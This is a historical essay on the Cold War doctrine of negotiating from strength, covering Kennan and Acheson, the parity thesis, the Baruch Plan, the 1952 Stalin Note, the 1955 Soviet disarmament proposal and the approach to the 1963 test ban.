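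Kennan took the argument to a much larger audience late that year in the Reith Lectures, an annual series on BBC radio. He proposed that American, British, Canadian and Soviet forces withdraw from Germany and perhaps from a wider area of Central Europe. A reunited Germany would stay out of both alliances, and the continent would have no nuclear weapons. Kennan saw little hope of ending the division of Germany, or of Europe, on any other terms. While Soviet troops remained, the peoples of Eastern Europe could either submit or revolt, and in 1956 the Soviet army had crushed a revolt in Hungary. The West could not drive that army out, so it would have to offer something in exchange, most obviously the withdrawal of its own troops from Germany.

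Lippmann had relied on American air and sea power to keep the Red Army from coming back. Kennan wanted to rely less on nuclear weapons, so he needed another way to defend the countries the armies would leave. He suggested local forces that he called militia, apparently with the formidable Swiss army in mind. Denis Healey, a British Labour politician who favoured withdrawal, thought this weakened the case. In *A Blueprint for Mutual Withdrawal*, he credited Kennan with doing as much as anyone to awaken international interest in the idea, but regretted that he had tied it to such a revolutionary defence strategy. According to King's *A Neutral Zone in Europe?*, Healey had once hoped that small nuclear weapons could defend Western Europe without destroying it, and took up withdrawal after losing confidence in that.

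The terms of any treaty were another difficulty. *Coexistence and Ideology* (1958) considered what would happen if the Hungarians rose again after Soviet troops had left. If the agreement did not specify what Moscow and the West could then do, a revolt might start a war. But if negotiators tried to settle the political future of the evacuated countries in advance, they would probably never agree, because Soviet leaders insisted on keeping the political status quo. Lippmann had hoped to avoid this problem by discussing armies and leaving governments aside, but after the Hungarian uprising it was much harder to believe that the two could be separated.

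### Acheson's reply

Acheson answered Kennan in a public statement on 11 January 1958 and again that April in a Foreign Affairs article, "The Illusion of Disengagement". John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state, wrote to say he was glad to see the January statement, although Acheson often criticised his policies. Dulles thought the lectures were harming policies that both parties shared.

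Acheson's main objection was that an equal withdrawal would favor the Soviet Union in practice, because Soviet troops could return to Central Europe in 12 to 18 hours while American troops would have to cross an ocean. He made this point most directly in a 1959 speech to NATO parliamentarians, reported in Time's *Half a Throat or None?* He also doubted that the Western withdrawal would stop at Germany. If it was good for the Germans, he argued, the French and others would ask for the same, and Americans at home would join in. Khrushchev had twice said that he wanted the United States to leave all its overseas bases, and Acheson thought that doing so would cut the West's striking power by at least half.

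Acheson argued that the West would get very little in return. He did not believe that any Communist government in Eastern Europe would survive if Soviet power left for good, so Moscow would always have to keep its forces ready to go back. A neutral Germany would be under constant pressure from the east, with no great power nearby to support it. He feared that it would eventually come to terms with Moscow, as Hitler's government had done in 1939.

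Some supporters of withdrawal said that the West should offer it even if Moscow was likely to refuse, because the refusal would be good propaganda. Acheson called this "profoundly false". He argued that if the Americans spent two or three years negotiating their withdrawal, Europeans would start to prepare for it, and Soviet negotiators would keep demanding more until the West had to refuse. NSC-68 had favoured peace offers as a tactic. The two positions can be reconciled, since an offer to withdraw would frighten allies in a way that an offer of free elections would not. But Acheson's warning shows that offers made for effect can do harm.

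In the 1959 speech, Acheson said it was easy to use the word negotiation "as a cover for a surrender". If one side demands something it has no right to and the other agrees to discuss how much to concede, even a compromise is a loss. But he thought the West could benefit from hard bargaining over disarmament that shortened the offensive reach of both sides' forces.

His point about geography is the strongest part of the reply, and neither Lippmann nor Kennan had a full answer to it. But it is a much stronger argument against withdrawal than against negotiating early on other subjects. A stronger United States would still have been an ocean away from Europe, so more strength would have helped only if Western Europe's own armies could have held off a Soviet attack, which was the condition Acheson had in mind.

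### The moment that never comes

The critics' central objection to building strength first is that the moment to negotiate never comes. By the policy's logic, a government should not negotiate while it is weak, because it will get poor terms, and need not negotiate once it is strong, because its rival cannot hurt it and time is on its side. Meanwhile, each side's build-up hardens the other's position, so a settlement becomes more difficult the longer they wait.

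A weak government has good reason to delay negotiations only if waiting will make it stronger, and strength can lose its value while the government builds it. In a 1953 article that Foreign Affairs reprints, Oppenheimer guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind in atomic weapons. This gave him little comfort because the twenty-thousandth American bomb would not in any deep sense offset the two-thousandth Soviet one. The danger was growing faster than anyone could reasonably expect Soviet politics to improve.

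A strong government may still have good reasons to talk, such as saving money, reducing the risk of war or securing terms before its lead shrinks. But the dilemma describes a real temptation to wait, and American officials felt it. In January 1950 Hickerson assumed that the United States could keep a wide atomic superiority, probably indefinitely, and advised it to stand on its existing position until the military had studied what a large Soviet stockpile would mean. Less than three months later, NSC-68 put off talks for the opposite reason, that the United States looked weak. Hickerson also had other reasons, including doubts about inspection, so his confidence in the American lead does not fully explain his advice.

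Two rivals can also be roughly equal, or each can lead in a different field, so a government need not be either weak or strong. Hickerson, like the drafters of NSC-68, considered trading American atomic bombs against Soviet ground forces, which does not require either side to be stronger overall.

The evidence on whether build-ups harden the other side is mixed. Kennan argued in the "X" article that Soviet leaders used a foreign menace to justify their rule, and Western rearmament made that menace more believable. West Germany's entry into NATO gave each side more to lose from reunification on the other's terms. But before Western rearmament had properly begun, Chuikov told Bohlen that Soviet troops must stay in Germany, citing German hatred. Acheson believed that Western strength would soften Moscow in the long run, because a thriving Western Europe would attract the peoples to its east.

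Soviet leaders also had a reason to wait. In an October 1959 article, Khrushchev predicted that the socialist countries would produce slightly more than half of the world's output once they had completed their current economic plans. When each government expects to grow stronger relative to the other, neither has much reason to settle now, although at least one must be wrong.

The standard for enough strength changed over time as well. In 1958 Acheson still wanted the conventional forces that NSC-68 had called for, but he also described changes in the Soviet Union after which talks on a united Germany could "for the first time be meaningful": living standards would rise, more people would take part in running the country, and Moscow would need less control over Eastern Europe. To a critic, this looked like a goal that kept receding. In *Against Kennan* (The Spectator, 1958), a review of another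 of Acheson's works, Geoffrey Barraclough complained that Acheson said nothing about the conditions for establishing relations with Communist states, as if the world were to stay divided for ever.

Barraclough overstated the point, since Acheson's article did give conditions. Acheson could also reply that the West had never completed the programme of 1950. He blamed the Eisenhower administration for relying on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation and neglecting other forces. Still, a government could not tell from his conditions when it had waited long enough. The dilemma identifies a real fault in any policy under which a government does not decide beforehand how much strength is enough and what it will then offer, though it does not prove that the moment can never come.

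Kennan kept to his view after the Soviet Union collapsed. In "The Failure in Our Success", a New York Times article of March 1994, he expected his old opponents to treat the collapse as proof that they had been right to wait. He answered that waiting had meant decades of heavy military spending and of Communist rule in Eastern Europe. But he accepted that nobody could know who had been right, because governments had tried only one course. Louis Halle, a former State Department colleague, had told Kennan in 1966 that he could not regard German reunification as urgent when it had never seemed possible. Kennan's caution applies to the whole alternative history he had hoped for, but Soviet records can help to settle the narrower question of whether Soviet leaders would have accepted particular terms in a particular year.

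## The case that binding limits need rough equality

According to the parity thesis, two rivals will accept binding limits on their main weapons only when they are roughly equal, because otherwise at least one of them expects to do better without a treaty. The thesis is based on what both governments expect, whereas Acheson, Lippmann and Kennan, who disagreed about when the West should negotiate, all started from how strong the West needed to be.

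A limit tends to fix the existing balance. A government that is behind but expects to catch up would give up its future gains by signing. It also has reason to refuse inspectors, who would expose its weakness. The government that is ahead may need its lead to defend allies, or hope to use it to win concessions, and will not give it up in return for a promise. Both sides prefer a limit, which saves them money and reduces the danger of war, only when neither expects to gain a usable advantage by building more weapons. If this is right, Acheson's build-up could not have led directly to arms treaties, which would have had to wait until the Soviet Union caught up.

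Morriss makes the boldest version of this argument in his master's thesis, *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899-1987* (1990). He weighed six influences on Soviet policy, including the economy, propaganda and the fear of nuclear war, and concluded that parity was the necessary condition for serious agreements. He argues that when Soviet leaders were behind, they negotiated while they armed, because talks bought time and might weaken their rivals' will to use their weapons. Parity did not guarantee a treaty, because Soviet leaders also needed a motive to sign, most often the wish to move resources into the civilian economy.

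### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came at the point of greatest imbalance, when only the United States had any. In September 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, advised Truman to use the lead before it shrank. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) called it a "momentary superiority" and guessed that the Soviet Union would learn to make a bomb in four to 20 years. He suggested approaching Moscow directly with an offer to stop making bombs and impound the existing ones if the Soviet Union and Britain accepted matching restraints. He warned that if Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would trust them less and work harder on their own bomb.

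Truman's government took the matter to the United Nations. Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position, and a board of consultants that included Oppenheimer wrote the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The consultants thought inspection alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, they also wanted to spread the plants among several countries so that no country would have a large advantage if the authority collapsed. The consultants had thus recognized part of the parity problem and tried to address it.

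Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system of control was working. Baruch said a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up "winning weapons".

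Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have had to expose its secrets before the United States disarmed, and under Gromyko's the United States would have had to disarm before it could be sure of Soviet compliance.

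Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw why Moscow would object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The plan required it to show both at the start, after which Washington could decide whether to continue. The Soviet position was also weaker than it looked, because in 1946 Soviet engineers were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Inspectors would have found out how far behind they were and where they worked, at a time when some American generals and columnists favoured a preventive attack. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, Khrushchev also worried about what inspectors would learn.

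Soviet delegates argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov denounced the plan as a way for the United States to keep its monopoly. Morriss largely agrees, arguing that any such agreement would have locked in Soviet inferiority for as long as only the Americans had the weapon.

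That charge fits the plan's early stages much better than its final one. If the plan had been completed, the United States would have had no bombs, and some of the authority's plants might have stood on Soviet soil. Baruch warned that a country that seized such a plant could make a bomb within 12 months, while a country starting from nothing would need several years. The finished system would therefore have brought the two countries closer to equality, but Moscow had no way to make Washington carry out the later stages.

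The plan could have failed even without the imbalance. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. But he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

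Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined". Inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would probably have looked to Stalin like a threat to the Soviet state's survival. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army, and quarrels over Eastern Europe and Iran had used up much of the trust left from the war. Baruch had also made removing the veto central to his public case, so he had little room to compromise. Acheson and Lippmann both thought the veto hardly mattered, because the treaty would collapse anyway if a great power broke it.

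In December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman called the result a tribute to the proposal's fairness. The vote had no practical effect because Moscow could block the plan in the Security Council.

The Soviet position softened before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In July 1946 Gromyko said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. That November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), thought that a 1947 Soviet proposal closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 1948 Moscow offered to let the ban and the controls begin at the same time. Being behind therefore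 did not stop the Soviet Union from offering concessions, though it is unclear whether it would have carried them out. The Wilson Center cautions that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not show that he wanted an agreement, and he had an interest in denying Washington any political benefit from its monopoly.

### A bargaining illustration

A simple version of political scientists' models shows when a weaker side will sign an agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries divide influence worth 100 in proportion to their military strength, which now stands at 70 to 30. They can race, which costs each 10, or agree on a division and save the money.

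If both countries expect a race to end at 55 to 45, and racing takes 10 from each, the weaker country expects to end up with 35. It will refuse a freeze that leaves it with 30. The stronger country expects to end up with 45, so it would rather give up as much as 55 than race. Any agreement that gives the weaker country between 35 and 55 is therefore better for both than a race. The stronger country has to concede something, but the shares do not have to be equal, since a division of 62 to 38 falls within that range.

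If both countries expect a race to leave the ratio at 70 to 30, the weaker one would end up with 20 after paying for the race. It will now accept the freeze at 30, although it is just as far behind as before.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the two disagree about the trend.

| What each side expects from a race (stronger to weaker) | Stronger side's net result | Weaker side's net result | Shares for the weaker side that both prefer to racing |
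|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect 55 to 45 | 45 | 35 | 35 to 55 |
| Both expect 70 to 30 | 60 | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| Stronger expects 75 to 25, weaker expects 50 to 50 | 65 | 40 | None |

In the last case, the weaker country wants at least 40 and the stronger will concede at most 35, so no deal is possible. Two countries can disagree about how a race would end and still reach a deal, because each saves 10 by not racing and can give up some of that saving. But their forecasts of the weaker country's share can differ by at most 20, their combined saving, and here they differ by 25.

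In 1946 the American and Soviet governments were in something like this position. One American war plan assumed that the country's atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. As late as 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Stalin thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. Neither government seems to have worried much about the cost of an arms race, so neither saw much to gain by avoiding one.

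Doubt about compliance can prevent a deal even if the two sides agree about the trend. In the first case, the weaker country expects 35 from a race. Suppose it agrees to stop its programme now, and the stronger country promises to disarm later until the shares are 60 to 40. If the stronger country keeps its promise, the weaker one gets 40. If the promise is broken and the weaker country has lost too much time to resume the race, it gets only 30. It should sign only if it thinks the chance of compliance is better than even. If inspectors have meanwhile exposed its bases, so that a broken promise would leave it with 25, that chance must be better than two in three. The stronger country also worries that its rival will take the concessions and keep building in secret.

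Inequality alone does not rule out an agreement. The Baruch Plan faced two other obstacles: the United States and the Soviet Union held very different views of the future, and neither trusted the other to complete the plan's stages.

### "Equality and equal security"

Soviet diplomats eventually made their version of the parity argument a formal principle, "equality and equal security". A forerunner was the "progressive-proportional" principle for cuts that the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932. As Morriss describes it, countries would keep their forces in the same relation to one another at every stage. This would not have made weaker countries equal, but it would have kept them from falling further behind as they disarmed, the risk Soviet leaders saw in the Baruch Plan.

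By the 1970s Moscow wanted recognition as an equal, and Washington endorsed the idea several times. In the Basic Principles of May 1972, the two governments recognised each other's security interests "based on the principle of equality" and rejected attempts to gain a one-sided advantage (American Foreign Relations, *Superpower Diplomacy*). They also disclaimed any special rights in world affairs (The World and Japan Database, 1972). Their principles of June 1973 for further strategic talks refer to "equal security interests" (United Nations treaty series). Equality and equal security appear together in the preamble to SALT II (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) and in the joint statement on later negotiations (CVCE, a European archive).

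The phrase joins two standards that can conflict, so both governments could endorse the principle without agreeing on what balance would satisfy it. Equality suggests the same ceiling for both countries, while equal security takes account of everything that threatens each of them. The Soviet Union could claim a right to more missiles than the United States under the second standard, because it faced American aircraft at bases near its borders as well as British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons. The 1972 agreement allowed it more missile launchers, partly to offset American bombers and forward bases, and the US Senate responded by insisting on roughly equal limits in future.

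Moscow also wanted status. Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, told Truman that Russia had become a major power and believed it was entitled to recognition as one. He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb, long-range bombers and bases within a thousand miles of their coasts, and they had none of these. A stronger government can grant equal status in a document without giving up any weapons, so Moscow could have gained recognition without military parity, though recognition would not have protected a Soviet reactor from an air raid.

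### Is equality necessary, or does it only help?

Morriss makes the strong version of the claim, that parity is necessary. A single binding agreement between clearly unequal rivals would refute it, provided that its supporters had defined parity beforehand. Morriss defines parity so broadly that the claim is hard to test. In his account, parity can be regional or worldwide, nuclear or conventional, and measured by quality or by numbers. With so many measures, a historian can nearly always find one on which two countries that signed a treaty were about equal.

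Some of Morriss's own evidence also counts against the claim that binding limits need rough equality. In 1937 the Soviet Union signed a naval treaty with Britain, a far stronger sea power, and accepted a six-year halt in building cruisers. Morriss reads the treaty as reinforcing the existing naval balance in Europe, but that balance was unequal. The treaty did not last long, however, and it included an escape clause in case Japan kept building. The test ban of 1963 is harder to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, because the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union signed.

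Equality is not sufficient either. In the terms of the illustration, suppose two countries stand at 50 to 50 but both expect a race to end at 35 to 65. The rising country expects to have 55 after the cost of the race, which is more than the 50 it would keep under an equal freeze, so it will refuse the freeze. Parity can produce a treaty only if both sides expect it to last, so their view of the trend matters as much as the current count.

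They also need to agree on what they are counting. Two countries with very unequal stockpiles can still be equal in the way that matters most if each has a second-strike capability. Supporters of the parity thesis can accept this only if they give up the idea that the weaker side must first match the stronger side weapon for weapon.

The weak version of the thesis is that equality makes agreement easier, above all on central weapons, the long-range nuclear forces each side relies on to deter the other. Zaidi and Dafoe take roughly this view of 1946. They list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the very different circumstances that might have allowed a deal, because it would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Equal ceilings are simple to propose and to defend at home. Unequal rivals have to decide how much a lead is worth and who gives up what first, and negotiators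 can be accused of having been cheated whatever they decide.

The weak version also explains why a treaty's subject matters. A ceiling on missiles directly restricts a country that is trying to catch up in missiles, while a ban on one kind of testing may leave it free to keep building, so it can sign while it is still behind. If the weak version is right, unequal rivals should be able to reach narrow agreements, but ceilings on their central weapons should usually come later, when both expect the balance to last.

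## Did waiting for strength cost a settlement? Germany and disarmament, 1952 to 1962

From 1952 to 1962, the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, yet the two governments agreed no limits on them. The parity thesis easily explains this, since the Soviet Union was still catching up. Critics of delay instead thought that Moscow had made offers worth exploring, and that Western governments passed them over because they expected to do better later. The two most important offers concerned Germany, in March 1952, and disarmament, in May 1955.

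### The Stalin Note

On 10 March 1952 the Soviet government sent the United States, Britain and France its principles for a German peace treaty. Germany would be reunified, without the lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers that it had lost in 1945. Foreign troops would leave within a year of the treaty taking effect. The new state could have an army for defence, but it could not join an alliance aimed at any country that had fought Germany in the war.

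Western governments took the note for a ruse to stop a West European defence pact, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?* They signed that pact, the European Defence Community treaty, on 27 May. It was to put West German soldiers into a joint European army. In their reply to Moscow, they asked for free elections throughout Germany once a United Nations commission had checked that conditions allowed them, and insisted that the resulting government be free to choose its allies. Moscow agreed in April to discuss elections but wanted the four occupying powers to supervise them. The exchange of notes ended in September without a conference.

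The condition that a united Germany be free to choose its allies took away the main thing Moscow could have gained. Western governments preparing for the 1955 Geneva talks still assumed that such a Germany would side with the West. A Soviet leader who accepted these terms would have given up East Germany and probably enlarged the opposing alliance.

Acheson put Western integration first because his strategy needed German manpower, and a long conference could have stalled the defence treaty in several parliaments. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had his own version of negotiation from strength, in which a stronger West would later reopen the question of East Germany on better terms. He feared that a neutral Germany would fall under Soviet pressure. The introduction to McCloy (1952), *Three Telegrams from U.S. High Commissioner John McCloy*, explains that Adenauer also believed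 the Federal Republic had to remain the only German state. Two days after the note, McCloy told Acheson that the West German reaction had so far been "gratifyingly level-headed". But the French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954, so the joint army that Acheson and Adenauer were protecting was never formed.

Soviet records that historians began to see in the 1990s have narrowed, but not ended, the argument over what Stalin wanted. *Die Stalin-Note vom 10. März 1952* (Zarusky 2002) collects the opposing readings. Wilfried Loth traced the note through its drafts in the Soviet foreign ministry and concluded that Stalin sincerely wanted a peace treaty and a neutral Germany. Hermann Graml and Gerhard Wettig disagreed. Wettig places the note within a campaign to turn West Germans against rearmament, in which Eastern propagandists tailored their arguments to each audience, even when those arguments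 contradicted one another. Peter Ruggenthaler, who studied the Soviet leadership's decisions on Germany from 1945 to 1952, concluded that the note was a bluff and that Stalin expected a refusal.

The evidence on Stalin's intentions favours Wettig and Ruggenthaler. The drafts of the note don't help much in deciding whether it was sincere, because officials would have drafted propaganda just as carefully. On 7 April 1952 Stalin told East German leaders that the West would reject any Soviet proposal on Germany and that they should organise their own state. Loth interprets this as disappointment, which is possible, but Stalin gave up very quickly for someone who had wanted a deal. A year later a secret Soviet memorandum, Turginov (1953), *On the Western Powers' Policy regarding the German Question*, credited the note with creating serious difficulties for American plans to arm West Germany. Moscow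 would have welcomed that whether or not the note was sincere. The Russian historian Vladimir Volkov concluded from work in the presidential archive that documents on Stalin's real motives do not exist, though he had seen only a small part of the relevant files.

Rolf Steininger, who published a large collection of British and American records on the note in 1985, distinguishes between a chance of reunification and a chance to find out whether reunification was possible. Ruggenthaler's evidence mainly concerns whether there was a chance of reunification. Steininger's criticism that Adenauer and the Western powers missed a chance to find out is harder to dismiss, because they decided against a conference without knowing what Soviet records would later show. But if Wettig is right, Moscow wanted delay, and a conference would have provided it.

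### The disarmament proposal of May 1955

The next major Soviet offer came after Stalin's death, in a United Nations subcommittee whose other members were the United States, Britain, France and Canada. In June 1954 Britain and France had proposed, with American support, to cut conventional forces and abolish nuclear weapons in linked stages. Moscow at first rejected the plan, then accepted it that September as a basis for talks. On 10 May 1955 it went much further and accepted the Western ceilings of 1 million to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. It also agreed that the elimination of nuclear weapons would begin only after three-quarters of the conventional cuts had been made.

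In the proposal, Soviet diplomats made the unusual admission that a government could make nuclear weapons without any inspectors detecting it. They instead suggested control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for preparations for a surprise attack. They also wanted an early halt to nuclear tests.

By then the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, according to Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990). Political scientists had often treated such talks as a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which both sides would rather disarm together than arm together but each is tempted to cheat. Rivals in that position can build cooperation by answering each concession with another. But Evangelista found from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so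 the model did not fit and Soviet concessions could not produce a treaty.

Moscow moved towards Western terms in May 1955, but by the end of the summer the United States had stopped endorsing them. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* records that Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, told Soviet diplomats that the United States now regarded its earlier positions as "reserved and inactive". It would neither withdraw nor reaffirm them while it studied inspection.

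American officials had a serious technical reason to doubt a ban on nuclear weapons. NSC-68 had foreseen the problem of hidden bomb material, and it had grown since. By 1955 both governments accepted that inspectors could not account for everything already made, so a ban would have left each side guessing what the other had kept. Stassen's first full report, in May 1955, therefore concentrated on surprise attack and aerial inspection. Eisenhower took this up at the Geneva summit in July with his Open Skies proposal, which combined inspection flights with an exchange of plans of military establishments.

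They also had less technical reasons. In June Eisenhower approved advice that a halt to hydrogen-bomb tests would be against American interests unless it was part of a comprehensive agreement with safeguards. The Soviet ceilings would also have affected West Germany, which had taken its seat in NATO the day before the proposal. A Council of Europe paper listed a West German army of 150,000 to 200,000 men, instead of the planned 500,000, among apparent Soviet aims. In January 1956 Stassen told the National Security Council that it was better to have no disarmament agreement unless the Soviet Union opened up and the United States gained strong assurance against surprise attack, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956).

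Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to drop the reservation. He told Stassen in his *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations* that it was "so damaging to us in its cold war effects" and that Washington could get the same results without it. He could not tell from Stassen's latest plan whether the United States still favoured a ban on nuclear weapons, even as an ultimate goal. He was also startled that the plan's inspection system might need 20,000 to 30,000 observers on the ground. In the UN debates of 1956, Andrei Gromyko accused the West of retreating from its former positions. A Western delegate denied this and said that Moscow had retreated too (United Nations, 1956).

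Both sides made further concessions. In October 1955 Eisenhower offered to accept the control posts the Soviets had proposed, alongside flights over each country. The next month Molotov said Moscow would consider aerial photography, but only in the last stage of disarmament. The two sides still disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first, as they had over the Baruch Plan. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation between great powers, classes Open Skies as a failure.

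The case for a missed chance is therefore stronger in 1955 than in 1952, because the documents show that Washington did not want the treaty on offer. It remains unclear whether Soviet leaders would have admitted enough inspectors to carry the treaty out.

### Austria and Antarctica

Five days after the disarmament proposal, the four occupying powers signed the Austrian State Treaty. Soviet troops left Austria after ten years, and the country declared itself permanently neutral. Acheson had asked for an Austrian treaty in the first of his seven points at Berkeley. In Austria, Moscow gave up territory it controlled, which it had not done in any of the cases he cited in 1950.

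Those who credit Western firmness point out that the West kept its own troops in Austria, refused to trade the country for concessions elsewhere, and went ahead with arming West Germany, which gave Moscow a reason to show the Germans what neutrality could bring. Others credit the change of Soviet leaders. Negotiators had agreed on most of the treaty by 1949, but Stalin held it up, and Molotov kept resisting until Nikita Khrushchev overruled him in 1955. The timing fits both explanations, because Khrushchev gained the upper hand in the same months that Western parliaments approved West Germany's entry into NATO. Neither group gives much weight to the American lead in warheads.

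The West also made a concession by accepting neutrality for Austria after refusing it for Germany, even though a neutral Austria separated NATO's forces in Germany from those in Italy. The agreement was easier to reach than a German one would have been because Austria was small and had kept a single elected government throughout the occupation. Moscow therefore had no Communist state there to abandon.

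The Antarctic Treaty of December 1959 bears more directly on arms control. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to ban military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Each could send observers to any station at any time and watch any area from the air. The Soviet Union thus accepted in Antarctica the kind of inspection that it refused at home. It had no missile sites or weak points there to hide, and neither government had to give up a weapon. The treaty shows that a large imbalance did not prevent binding and verified limits when the two governments had little to give up, but not how either would have acted where its main forces were at stake.

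### Coral Bell on the moment that receded

Coral Bell, a former Australian diplomat, wrote the first full study of the doctrine, *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). She had no access to official papers and worked from the public record and interviews in Washington. Essays in Ball and Lee (2014), *Power and International Relations*, set out her argument. Bell distinguished the doctrine from containment, whose supporters expected the contest to end only when the Soviet Union changed from within, whereas negotiation from strength offered hope of a diplomatic settlement before then.

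According to a passage from Bell in Kirkus Reviews' *Negotiation from Strength*, the phrase "negotiation from strength" was attractive because it combined the view of diplomacy as compromise with the view of it as a continuation of war by other means. It could therefore satisfy both those in the alliance who wanted talks and those who dreaded them. Bell concluded that the phrase had shaped policy and expectations, and was more than a comforting slogan for democratic voters.

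Bell thought the West kept waiting to be strong enough to negotiate partly because NATO had set a target it could not reach. Its members never raised the forces that their own plans called for, because they would not pay for them. Western leaders kept pursuing absolute military strength and lost sight of how strong they already were relative to the Soviet Union in the early and middle 1950s. When the balance was most favourable, the political climate at home made it hard for Secretary of State Dulles to negotiate, and he himself distrusted negotiation. By the early 1960s Soviet diplomacy had narrowed the agenda largely to the status of West Berlin, and Bell judged the West's negotiating position of 1960 "much inferior" to that of 1950.

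Bell also explained why a nuclear lead was a poor means of changing the map. Governments, like individuals, risk more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A threat of nuclear war was believable in defence of West Berlin, but few people would believe that a prosperous democracy would risk one to free Poland. Negotiation from strength needed threats of this less believable kind, because it aimed to improve on the existing settlement. If she was right, more warheads would have done little to bring the moment to negotiate closer.

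Some contemporaries suspected that the West's position would not improve with time. *When the Big Four Meet*, in The New Republic, disputed the claim that a summit was premature because Western strength was rising, arguing that the reverse could be true. In November 1957 the Gaither Panel, a group of outside advisers, told Eisenhower that the American strategic position relative to the Soviet Union would be at its strongest during the next two to three years, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*. By Acheson's reasoning, that was the time to seek terms. Test-ban talks began in 1958 but had produced no treaty by the end of 1962, and Washington made no new offer on Germany that Moscow was likely to accept.

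Spangler (1991), in *Force and Accommodation in World Politics*, agrees with Bell that American leaders too often undervalued conciliation, but credits Eisenhower and Dulles with combining force and concessions well in the 1958 crises over Berlin and the Chinese island of Quemoy. Bell's own later view also makes 1960 look less decisive. In the 1990s she judged the Soviet gains of those years hollow, because the West German and Japanese economies went on to far outperform the Communist ones. Waiting may have weakened the West's bargaining position for a decade but still benefited the West over four decades.

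### The course nobody tried

Archives can show what Stalin told his allies in April 1952, but not how he would have responded to an actual offer at a conference that never met, with West German voters watching. Nor can they show whether the Soviet leaders of 1955 would have given up their secrecy for a treaty, a choice they never faced because Washington did not press its own earlier terms.

This also makes the decade a weak test of whether superiority brings a rival to accept limits. In a fair test, the stronger government would have offered its rival something in return, and the United States seldom did. It demanded that a united Germany be free to join NATO, which would have been a loss for Moscow, and its Open Skies proposal would have required Moscow to reveal its forces before anyone had reduced theirs. Moscow's refusals are consistent with the parity thesis, but they are just as consistent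 with the simpler explanation that the terms were bad for the Soviet Union at any ratio of warheads.

The record is clearer about the United States, the stronger side. Acheson's doctrine depended on a government recognising when it had enough strength and then negotiating. In 1955 the United States suspended its proposals after the Soviet Union had moved towards them, and in 1957 a panel of its advisers told it that its relative position was about to peak. Neither event led it to state its terms for a settlement.

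## The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty: an agreement under American superiority

The test-ban talks that began in 1958 produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The treaty is therefore the hardest case for the parity thesis, which holds that binding limits need rough equality. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground and did not have to admit inspectors. Moscow had rejected similar Western offers in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so something besides the balance of warheads had probably changed by 1963.

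### A ban that needed inspectors

Public fear of fallout put nuclear testing on the agenda. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive dust over a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew died. That year President Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its own tests, which put pressure on Washington to do the same.

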